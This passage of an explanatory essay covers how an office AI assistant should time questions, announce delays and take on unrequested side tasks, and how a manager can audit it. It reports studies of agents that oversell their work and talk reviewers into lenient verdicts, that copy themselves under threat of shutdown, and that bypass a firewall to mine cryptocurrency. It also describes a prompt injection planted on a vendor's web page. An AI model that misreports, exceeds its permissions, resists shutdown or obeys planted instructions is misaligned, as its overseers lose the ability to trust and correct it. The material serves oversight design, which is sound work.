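q(k)·(η + w/a) > c.

When a search succeeds, the human doesn't have to answer a question and the agent avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. With w and η at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the agent should give up after five failed searches. How soon it should ask the human depends on κ, the burden of interrupting. It should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if κ is 8.

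Wang and colleagues proved that having useful work left to do can be a reason to ask the question sooner. Suppose one search settles whether the answer is in the records, there is a 50% chance that it is, and the human is free half the time. Let w = κ = η = 1 and c = 0.1.

If an agent with no other work searches first, it loses 1.1 for the first period and the search. The search fails half the time, and the agent then loses 1 for the question, 2 for an average wait of two periods, and 1 for the answer. The expected loss is 1.1 + ½ × 4 = 3.1. If the agent instead asks at once, and searches only if the human turns out to be busy, the expected loss is 3.3. With one unit of other work, asking at once has the lower expected loss.

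| Situation | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of other work, delay costs a tenth as much | 1.35 | 1.98 |

An agent that asks at once can work while the human answers, whereas searching uses time it needs for the work. But in this example, asking at once gains only 0.05, or 1.4%, and raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%.

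The last row applies the model to a side task, where delay usually does little harm because nobody is waiting for the work. Asking sooner then has no advantage, and searching first is much better. The result in favor of asking early is therefore more useful for requested work. If the manager has ordered the budget comparison for this afternoon, the assistant should ask about tax now and format the tables in the meantime. If it is preparing the comparison unasked, it should look through the old reports first. It can also drop the task or prepare both versions, options the model doesn't include.

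An agent that can withdraw a question also has more reason to ask. In the same example, an agent that had to stop searching once it asked would search first, at a cost of 3.60. In a wider set of cases, the option to withdraw always lowered the total cost, but in 19% to 40% of them it increased the number of answers the human gave. Wang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

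When several agents share one person, their questions compete for that person's attention. Wang and colleagues proved that no ranking based on each task separately always picks the best question to answer next. In their example, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer is unlikely to be there. With only these two tasks, the human should answer A first. If a third task is certain to need the human's answer, the human should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the human free to answer the third.

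One scheduling method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 18% to 31% below the costs of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with language-model agents doing procurement tasks.

The model assumes that the human has the same chance of being free in every period, whatever happened before, and that the agent knows all the probabilities. The first assumption doesn't hold for a manager who has just entered a two-hour meeting. The assistant should use the calendar forecast here too, and save any question that can wait until the meeting ends.

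### Keeping a question open without interrupting

How much a notice or question burdens the principal depends partly on how it reaches them. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, argue that designers should expect people to give a background task only a few seconds of attention at a time. The task should continue while the user is away. When the user returns, they should be able to see its current state, the available actions and any need for input without reading through old messages. Questions that can wait should stay available without interrupting the user, while urgent decisions need a stronger signal.

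Orvlet, a desktop prototype, shows each task at the edge of the screen as a small label with its status and main control. The label fades after three seconds without activity. If the agent needs information, its question also appears at the edge, and the cursor stays where the user is typing. The question remains until the user reads or dismisses it, and the reply stays attached to the task.

The office assistant could display its update in the same way, as a label reading "Update at 6:00, away 3 minutes" that opens into the full notice. This would disrupt the manager much less than a message that requires immediate attention. The label suits a manager at a screen, but one on a train may not see it until it is too late to object, so the assistant shouldn't rely on it when it needs an answer by a certain time.

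Another of their recommendations applies to updates. If a control no longer does what it used to, the interface should show the change instead of silently giving the same button a new meaning. It should also show when the agent can't establish the current state of a task. After an update goes wrong, "status unknown" is more useful to the manager than a label that still reads "ready".

Jin and colleagues present a position and a prototype, but they didn't test whether users were less distracted or noticed what they needed to. Their examples include playing music and comparing share prices, where missing a notice does little harm. They leave open how to coordinate questions from several tasks. Grouping questions reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent question. They also warn that a user who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily prefer silence.

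### What an announced delay changes

A manager who writes during the update needs to know how long the wait will be. Suppose the update can't pause, the request arrives at a random point in its 40 minutes, and the manager could do the job alone in 15 minutes. A manager who doesn't know about the update and keeps waiting will wait 20 minutes on average. If the assistant's machine automatically replies with the time remaining, the manager can wait when it is under 15 minutes and otherwise do the job alone, which cuts the average delay to 12.2 minutes.

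Queueing researchers have studied such announcements mainly for services with many customers. Hassin (1986), in *Consumer Information in Markets with Random Product Quality*, analysed a revenue-maximising server that may hide the length of its queue. Customers who can't see the queue use the usual distribution of waiting times to decide whether to join.

A server can gain by hiding its queue when demand is low, because the average wait is acceptable and everyone joins, including people who would have left if they had seen an unusually long queue. When the average wait is too long, hiding the queue drives away people who would have found a short one, so the server may gain by revealing it. Hassin showed that when a server prefers to hide its queue, forcing it to reveal the queue is sometimes but not always best for society. Encouraging secrecy is never best when the server prefers to reveal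 the queue.

The ambiguity depends on having many customers, because each one who joins may delay others and doesn't take their waiting into account. A single manager bears all the delay from their own requests, so accurate information improves their decision or leaves it unchanged, apart from the time it takes to read. Like the seller, though, a vendor that earns money from every request may prefer that the manager not know how long the assistant will be busy.

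Armony, Shimkin and Whitt (2009), in *The Impact of Delay Announcements in Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, studied call centres with more callers than the staff can serve. They proposed telling each new caller how long the last person to reach staff had waited. In their simulations, this halved the average wait of the callers who got through.

A simplified version of their model shows how. Suppose callers arrive 20% faster than the staff can serve them, and the time before a caller hangs up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. One caller in six has to leave eventually, whatever the centre announces. Without an announcement, the wait w settles where enough callers have hung up:

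1.2·e^(−w/10) = 1,

which gives 1.8 minutes. Now the centre announces w. Suppose as many callers leave at once as would otherwise have hung up by then, and the rest hang up at the same rate as before. The condition becomes

1.2·e^(−w/10)·e^(−w/10) = 1,

and the wait falls to 0.9 minutes. The staff serve as many people as before, but those who leave do so earlier and spend less time in the queue.

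This saving comes from other people leaving, so it doesn't carry over to a single principal. The manager gains only by making a better choice. An announcement may also have a stronger effect than its sender intends. According to *Refined Models for Efficiency-Driven Queues with Applications to Delay Announcements and Staffing*, data from telephone services show that announcements can make callers suddenly more likely to hang up. A manager who reads "busy for 35 minutes" may likewise give up on a request, even though the assistant could have paused its task to handle it.

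When there are many customers, their reactions to an announcement can also make it wrong. If a call centre announces a long wait, more callers hang up and the true wait becomes shorter. Armony and colleagues therefore look for an announced wait that remains correct after callers have reacted to it, and warn that repeatedly correcting the announcement can make it swing back and forth. *The impact of delay announcements on hospital network coordination* (2019) reports evidence of such swings among hospitals in the United States. Wait estimates based on past averages can send patients to whichever hospital was recently quiet, and waits can become longer overall. An office whose staff choose among several assistants could have the same problem. With one manager and one assistant, the main effect is simply that pausing the update for a half-hour request makes it finish half an hour later, so the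 assistant should correct the time in its notice.

Armony and colleagues' advice on wording is easier to apply to an assistant. They recommend explaining what has happened and what the caller might do, and they quote the maxim that "uncertain waits feel longer than known finite waits". A caller may be able to take in only one number, while a screen can show how long the last several people waited. The assistant could give only the finishing time in a phone alert, and add on the screen that its last five updates took between 36 and 47 minutes.

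### Whether a vague promise means anything

A caller who hears "we will be with you shortly" can't check it, and saying it costs the company nothing. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *We Will Be Right with You* (Allon, Bassamboo and Gurvich, 2011) models a company that chooses its announcements strategically and customers who interpret them with suspicion. In the model, unverifiable announcements can still raise both the company's profit and the customers' expected benefit.

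Kellogg Insight's *We Will Be Right with You* (2010), an article about the research, explains that two messages are often enough. The company announces low congestion when the queue is below a certain length and high congestion when it is above. Customers follow the advice because it is usually in their interest too. Those with urgent business stay, and the others call back later. But a company that gains from keeping people who would be better off leaving has a reason to be vague. In the article, Allon describes a firm that told everyone in the first ten places that they were first in line.

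This reasoning requires only one sender and one listener, so much of it applies to the assistant. In the example with the 15-minute job, telling the manager "less than 15 minutes" or "more than 15 minutes" leads to the same choices as giving the exact time remaining, and the same average loss of 12.2 minutes. The manager can believe these messages if the assistant gains nothing by misleading them. If the assistant scored higher for every request it kept, it would have a reason to answer "back soon" every time, and the manager would learn to ignore that answer.

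Precise messages still have an advantage, because the assistant often doesn't know how long the manager's alternative would take. "Finished by 6:50" also lets the manager notice when the assistant is late, whereas "back soon" sets no clear deadline.

### When the server leaves and waits to be called back

Guo and Hassin, in *Strategic Behavior and Social Optimization in Markovian Vacation Queues*, studied a case closer to side tasks, in which a server leaves when its queue is empty and returns only when N customers are waiting. An assistant would follow this policy if it kept working on side tasks until three requests had built up. If customers arrive at rate λ, the policy adds an average of (N − 1)/(2λ) to the wait. At the manager's daytime rate of one request every two hours, waiting for three requests adds an average of two hours. The first request waits four hours, the second two, and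 the third not at all.

If customers can see the queue and whether the server is working, and switching costs nothing, the server should always return for the first customer. If they can't see these things, the answer depends on demand. Suppose each customer would accept a total time of up to four times the average service time. The server should return for the first customer if full demand would keep it busy no more than half the time, and wait until there are three customers if full demand would keep it busy at least three-quarters of the time.

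This odd result depends on competition among customers. In a busy hidden queue, people keep joining until the wait cancels out the benefit, so a faster return attracts more people without making anyone better off. A longer absence drives some of them away and reduces running costs. A single manager wouldn't cancel out the benefit this way, so the assistant has no reason to stay away longer when the manager is busy. If switching to a request takes a lot of effort, it may still make sense for the assistant to wait briefly and collect several, but the manager should know about the delay.

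Guo and Hassin also found that nobody joining is a stable outcome whenever N is more than 1. Someone who expects no other customers has no reason to wait for a server that will never return. In an office, several employees could each give up on an assistant for this reason, although together they have enough work to bring it back. A single manager who knows the rule can send three requests at once, but one who doesn't may conclude that the assistant is broken and stop writing. A label reading "working on notes, send any message to interrupt" would prevent this, as long as one message is enough.

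## Checking afterwards whether the agent judged well

The office assistant bases its decisions mostly on its own estimates of how long the update will take, how likely the manager is to write in the meantime and how much the new version will help. An assistant that halved every time estimate and doubled every benefit could justify a side task at almost any hour. The assistant also chooses how to label its tasks. If the manager lets it do routine maintenance without asking, it can spend an evening copying a data supplier's catalogue and call that "index maintenance".

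### What the manager can't see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and knows things the other can't easily find out. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to language-model agents and distinguishes hidden information from hidden action. Hidden information is what the agent knows before the work begins, such as a dealer's knowledge that a used car is faulty. Hidden action is what the agent does unobserved afterwards, such as slacking off when the boss is out. The assistant's estimates rest on hidden information, because the manager hasn't read the files the assistant has read, can't interpret its internal calculations, and usually sees an explanation the assistant wrote after deciding.

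Human agents often exploit such an advantage because their interests differ from the principal's. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, hold that an artificial agent "has no interests of its own", which removes this source of trouble. Better instructions could then fix errors of specification, but Darapaneni and colleagues list two other gaps. The agent may act on information the principal never sees, and the principal may see results without the actions behind them. In their example, a purchasing agent reads a web page on which a vendor has planted an instruction to ignore a rival's prices. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

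There is also evidence that agents' reports can make their work look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. The author mainly blames training that rewarded work for looking successful when graders couldn't easily check it, and doesn't think coherent hostile goals are the cause. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, and both models are now out of date.

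Models do much better on short tasks with answers that a program can check. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 such tasks under four conditions, and false claims of success did not exceed 1.7% in any condition. But the benefit of a side task is usually hard to check. The manager can look for bias without settling whether the assistant has interests. Honest mistakes about the length of a task should include both overestimates and underestimates, while a learned habit of making work look good would push most of the mistakes in the same direction.

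### Three cases of agents using too much

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, storage and command lines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. A researcher who wasn't its owner asked an agent called Ash to write the time into a file and watch for the entry to go out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash mentioned the waste of resources but left both programs running.

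In the same study, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. In another test, a researcher asked two agents to remember every exchange, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes until the mail server stopped working. The agents didn't warn the owner about the growing storage use.

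These were mostly plain mistakes. Somebody had requested the work, and the agents failed to limit it or to notice that the request came from the wrong person. But during the nine days Ash and Flux also designed an agent-coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, which comes close to a side task. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents very rarely used the available ways to work unprompted, even when told to act autonomously. The study is therefore better evidence about agents that can't stop a task than about agents that start too many of their own.

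The conversation also used very few tokens, so Springdrift's hourly cap of 500,000 would never have caught it, and it needed an end date instead. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 1,017 user reports of similar faults, in which agents kept running without useful progress. These make up 15.4% of its collection, but a collection of failures can't show how often agents fail overall.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. They ran 21 models ten times each in two situations, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. In one, the agent had to restore its overloaded service to a healthy level. In the other, the agent had to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service.

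A clean record on one kind of task is weak evidence about how an agent will behave on another. When the service was under threat of shutdown, 11 of the 21 models made more copies than the task required in at least some trials. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 90% of its shutdown trials but never in the overload task, while Qwen-2.5-72B did so in every overload trial but never under threat of shutdown.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the overload task with an instruction not to use any of the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90% to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Their results table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial, although they write in the text that the Claude models complied perfectly. When they added a threat to replace the agent if it failed, o4-mini's share rose to 30%, but that is a difference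 of one trial out of ten.

The agents had orders to keep a service running, and the researchers counted setting up a separate copy of it as success. The agents acquired the surplus copies while doing requested work, so the copies weren't strictly side tasks. The models are also old, so we can infer little about current agents from the percentages.

*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes how Alibaba trained its agent model ROME, reports the case closest to a side task. The company's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts returned in several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had connected to an outside computer in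 a way that could bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. The team also found that it had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

No prompt had requested any of this, and the assigned tasks didn't require it. The paper confirms the mining at first hand, but it gives no figures for how much computing power the agent diverted or how often. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It isn't clear from the record whether the agent mined because extra resources would help with its other goals, which would make this a side task of the acquisition kind, or was repeating something that training had happened to reward, which would make it a fault. Either way, badly worded tasks are a poor explanation for work that had nothing to do with them.

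### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Alibaba's team learned about the mining from a firewall, and the manager also needs a record that the assistant can't edit. The assistant should log its forecasts before each side task, and a separate program then adds what happened.

| What the assistant states first | What another program records | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length and latest finish | Actual start and finish | Tasks overrun more often than stated |
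| Longest uninterruptible stretch | Longest time before it could switch to a request | Actual stretches are longer |
| Chance of a request during the task | Whether one came, and how long it waited | Requests come more often than forecast |
| Benefit | Use of the draft, or crashes before and after | Benefits fall short on average |
| Type of task | Files changed, addresses contacted, programs left running | A "clean-up" that opens accounts or fills the disk |

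The log should also name the stored rule or note that prompted the task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a stored rule can keep tasks succeeding while multiplying the resources they use, and that a monitor may detect the problem without identifying the rule responsible. To separate faults from poor judgement, the manager can use items from the checklist in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), such as endless loops and repeating an identical failed command. A task that hung needs a repair, while one that ran as planned for a trivial benefit suggests a bad estimate.

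Forecasts of how long tasks will take are the easiest to test. Suppose the assistant gives a latest finishing time that should hold for nine tasks in ten. Over 50 tasks, about five should overrun. If its forecasts are accurate, ten or more would overrun only about 2% of the time. If an update forecast to take 40 minutes takes 60, the expected extra wait during the day more than doubles, from 6.0 minutes to 12.8.

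For the chance of a request, the manager can use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the assistant states a chance p, the score is (p − x)², where x is 1 if a request arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A low score is good. When the true chance is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. An assistant that is judged by this score therefore has no reason to shade its forecast. It should log forecasts for tasks it decides against as well. Otherwise the record covers only the occasions when it thought the risk was low, and nobody can tell whether it was too cautious on the others.

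The main test is whether the share of idle gaps that end in a delayed request stays within 10%, the limit the manager set by choosing an acceptable slowdown. Suppose a month's record contains 200 gaps. An assistant with a delay rate of exactly 10% would cause 20 delays on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2, so the count would be between 12 and 28 in about 95% of such months. The manager therefore has no grounds for complaint at 26 delays. Chance is a poor explanation for 35, because an assistant at the 10% limit would reach that number less than once in a thousand months.

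The test can miss a moderate excess. If the true share were 15%, the monthly count would exceed 28 only about six times in ten. Delays may also cluster in a hectic week, which makes the count vary more than the formula assumes. A manager who repeats the test every day will eventually see a false alarm, so it's better to choose the test dates in advance.

Benefits are harder to verify. If the assistant gave each of 50 drafts a 40% chance of being useful and the manager used eight, it was clearly too optimistic. But a month without crashes doesn't prove that the clean-ups prevented any. Su recommends changing the conditions for a small random share of tasks and comparing the results. The assistant could skip some clean-ups at random, as long as a crash would do little damage, but it shouldn't skip security patches this way.

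### Choosing what to inspect

Checking only whether requested work succeeds would miss much unrequested activity. *AgentSpy* (2026) reports that assessors flagged 16 of 88 cases in which an agent had passed a task on all three attempts. The largest group, eight tasks, involved network access that nobody had requested. In five tasks, the agent had explored its surroundings, such as the folders around its workspace. Some of this activity may have been harmless, but none of it showed in the test results.

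The manager can have another AI system read the logs, but shouldn't let the assistant choose or instruct that reviewer. The Redwood Research author found that agents sometimes gave their reviewers instructions that led to more lenient reviews, and that agents' write-ups could convince a reviewer that unfinished work was complete. The reviewer should therefore start from the separate program's record and read the assistant's summary last, if at all. Reviewers also caught more when the author told them what kind of cheating to look for. It can also help to ask the assistant directly whether it completed all its instructions. When the author asked models this, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

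Several checks are better than one if they are independent. If each of two checks catches half of all false claims, a quarter get past both. Su multiplies miss rates this way to set a limit on the gain from cheating. But two reviewers who rely on the same flattering summary will tend to miss the same things, so the second adds little.

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of how many actions to review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Harm grows when later unreviewed actions build on earlier mistakes, at a rate β. The average cost per action is

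c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

which is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. If h is 30% of c and β is 1.5, the manager should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. With ten side tasks a day, that means reading about two. If the expected harm is at least as large as the cost of a review, the manager should read them all. Nobody has measured these quantities for real agents, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is a guide to which tasks need more attention.

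The manager should choose at random which tasks to review, because an agent that could predict the choice would only have to behave well on those. Random checks find persistent problems fairly quickly. Suppose the manager examines 8 of 20 regular side tasks each week and notices a fault in an examined task 80% of the time. If a fault persists in one task, the manager has a 32% chance of finding it in the first week and a 69% chance within three weeks. A single misuse of the office's money would still go undetected about two times in three, so the agent should get approval before doing anything that could cause serious damage in one step.

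The manager can also test the assistant before giving it more freedom. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which an AI auditor continues a conversation as the same user, applies no pressure and watches what the agent does. An office could do this on a copy of its machine, with a finished letter, an empty inbox and several tempting side tasks.

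### Requests the manager never makes

The log, like the record of idle gaps, leaves out any request that the manager holds back because the assistant will probably be busy, so the measured delays understate the harm.

Suppose an assistant's side tasks would delay 35 requests in a month with 200 gaps, which would fail the test. The manager learns when the assistant tends to be busy and holds back 20 of those requests. The record now shows about 180 gaps and 15 delays, or 8%, so the assistant passes. Its service hasn't improved, and the manager has gone without its help 20 times.

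A fall in requests may mean that the manager has stopped asking because the assistant is often busy. It can also mean that the assistant prepares well and answers some questions before the manager asks them, as ProAct did in Hu and colleagues' simulations. To find out which, the office could alternate ordinary weeks with weeks in which the assistant does the same side tasks at night and stays free all day. Preparation continues in both, so a difference in requests should come mainly from availability. The manager has to know which weeks are which, since a manager who still expects the assistant to be busy won't write more often.

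At ten requests a day, detecting a loss of a fifth of all requests takes about two months, and longer if the manager writes in bursts or is slow to change habits. Twenty free days would bring about 200 requests. If 20 ordinary days brought 160, the difference of 40 would be about twice its standard deviation of 19, which is just enough to take seriously.

Other traces appear sooner. Requests may bunch up just before a regular maintenance window or just after a "busy" label disappears. The manager may open the assistant's status display, see that it is occupied and leave without writing, and the display can count these visits. New letters that the assistant would normally have drafted may appear in the shared folder. The manager can also answer a weekly question about whether there was anything they didn't ask for because they thought the assistant was busy. People forget such moments, so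 the answers will probably undercount them, but even one example shows that the delay figures are incomplete.

### Fixed budgets and case-by-case judgement

Since the estimates may be biased and the checks are slow, the manager might prefer to set a fixed limit on the time the assistant spends on side tasks. Suppose the assistant may spend at most 40 minutes of each eight-hour day on work that can't be interrupted. A request that arrives at a random time then has a one in twelve chance of arriving during such work, and the average extra wait is about 1.7 minutes. If the assistant filled every idle moment with 40-minute tasks, the average extra wait would be 20 minutes. The limit keeps the delay small however valuable the assistant claims its tasks are, unless it keeps choosing the worst moments to do them.

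The drawback of a fixed budget is that it doesn't adjust to circumstances. It would block an urgent patch if the assistant had already used its 40 minutes that day, and would limit useful work even while the manager was on holiday. Judging each task separately avoids both mistakes, provided the assistant's estimates are good.

Su's framework combines the two. Each agent has a budget that the surrounding software enforces. Its permissions expand in steps, from reading to drafting, then sending messages, then running code or using paid services. An agent moves up after verified good work and down after a verified incident. Spending money, signing or deleting always needs the principal's approval.

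The evidence for this design is limited. In Su's simulation, the full system cut the share of false claims from 33% to 12% and more than doubled the value obtained for the resources used. Removing the permission levels lowered that value by 48%, but largely because the agent could no longer do some valuable tasks, so this doesn't show that earning permissions makes an agent more careful. Su also chose the rules for how the simulated agent responds to incentives, and neither the simulation nor the test with real models covered side tasks.

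In the test with real models, telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference. Sending valuable tasks to a stronger model with more room to think, and allowing a second attempt after a failed check, raised success from 90% to 100% at 4.8 times the cost. These results fit Darapaneni and colleagues' view that incentive pay does not influence an artificial agent, and that principals should rely on monitoring and built-in limits.

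Rewards could also do harm. Su warns that if an agent benefits from continuing to run, it loses something by being shut down, and a capable agent may learn to protect itself. Rewarding long service brought almost no benefit in the simulation, so the office can leave it out. The manager should also be able to cut the budget or replace the assistant at any time, whatever its record.

A small budget seems the best start for the office. The assistant chooses which side tasks to do within its daily minutes and weekly tokens, and asks when an urgent patch would exceed them. If it passes the tests for a month and the manager can't recall any withheld requests, the manager might raise the budget by a quarter. If it fails a test, the manager might halve the budget and look for the cause. The separate program should count every minute and token, including those the assistant labels as maintenance,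 because an exemption would give the assistant a reason to label everything that way.
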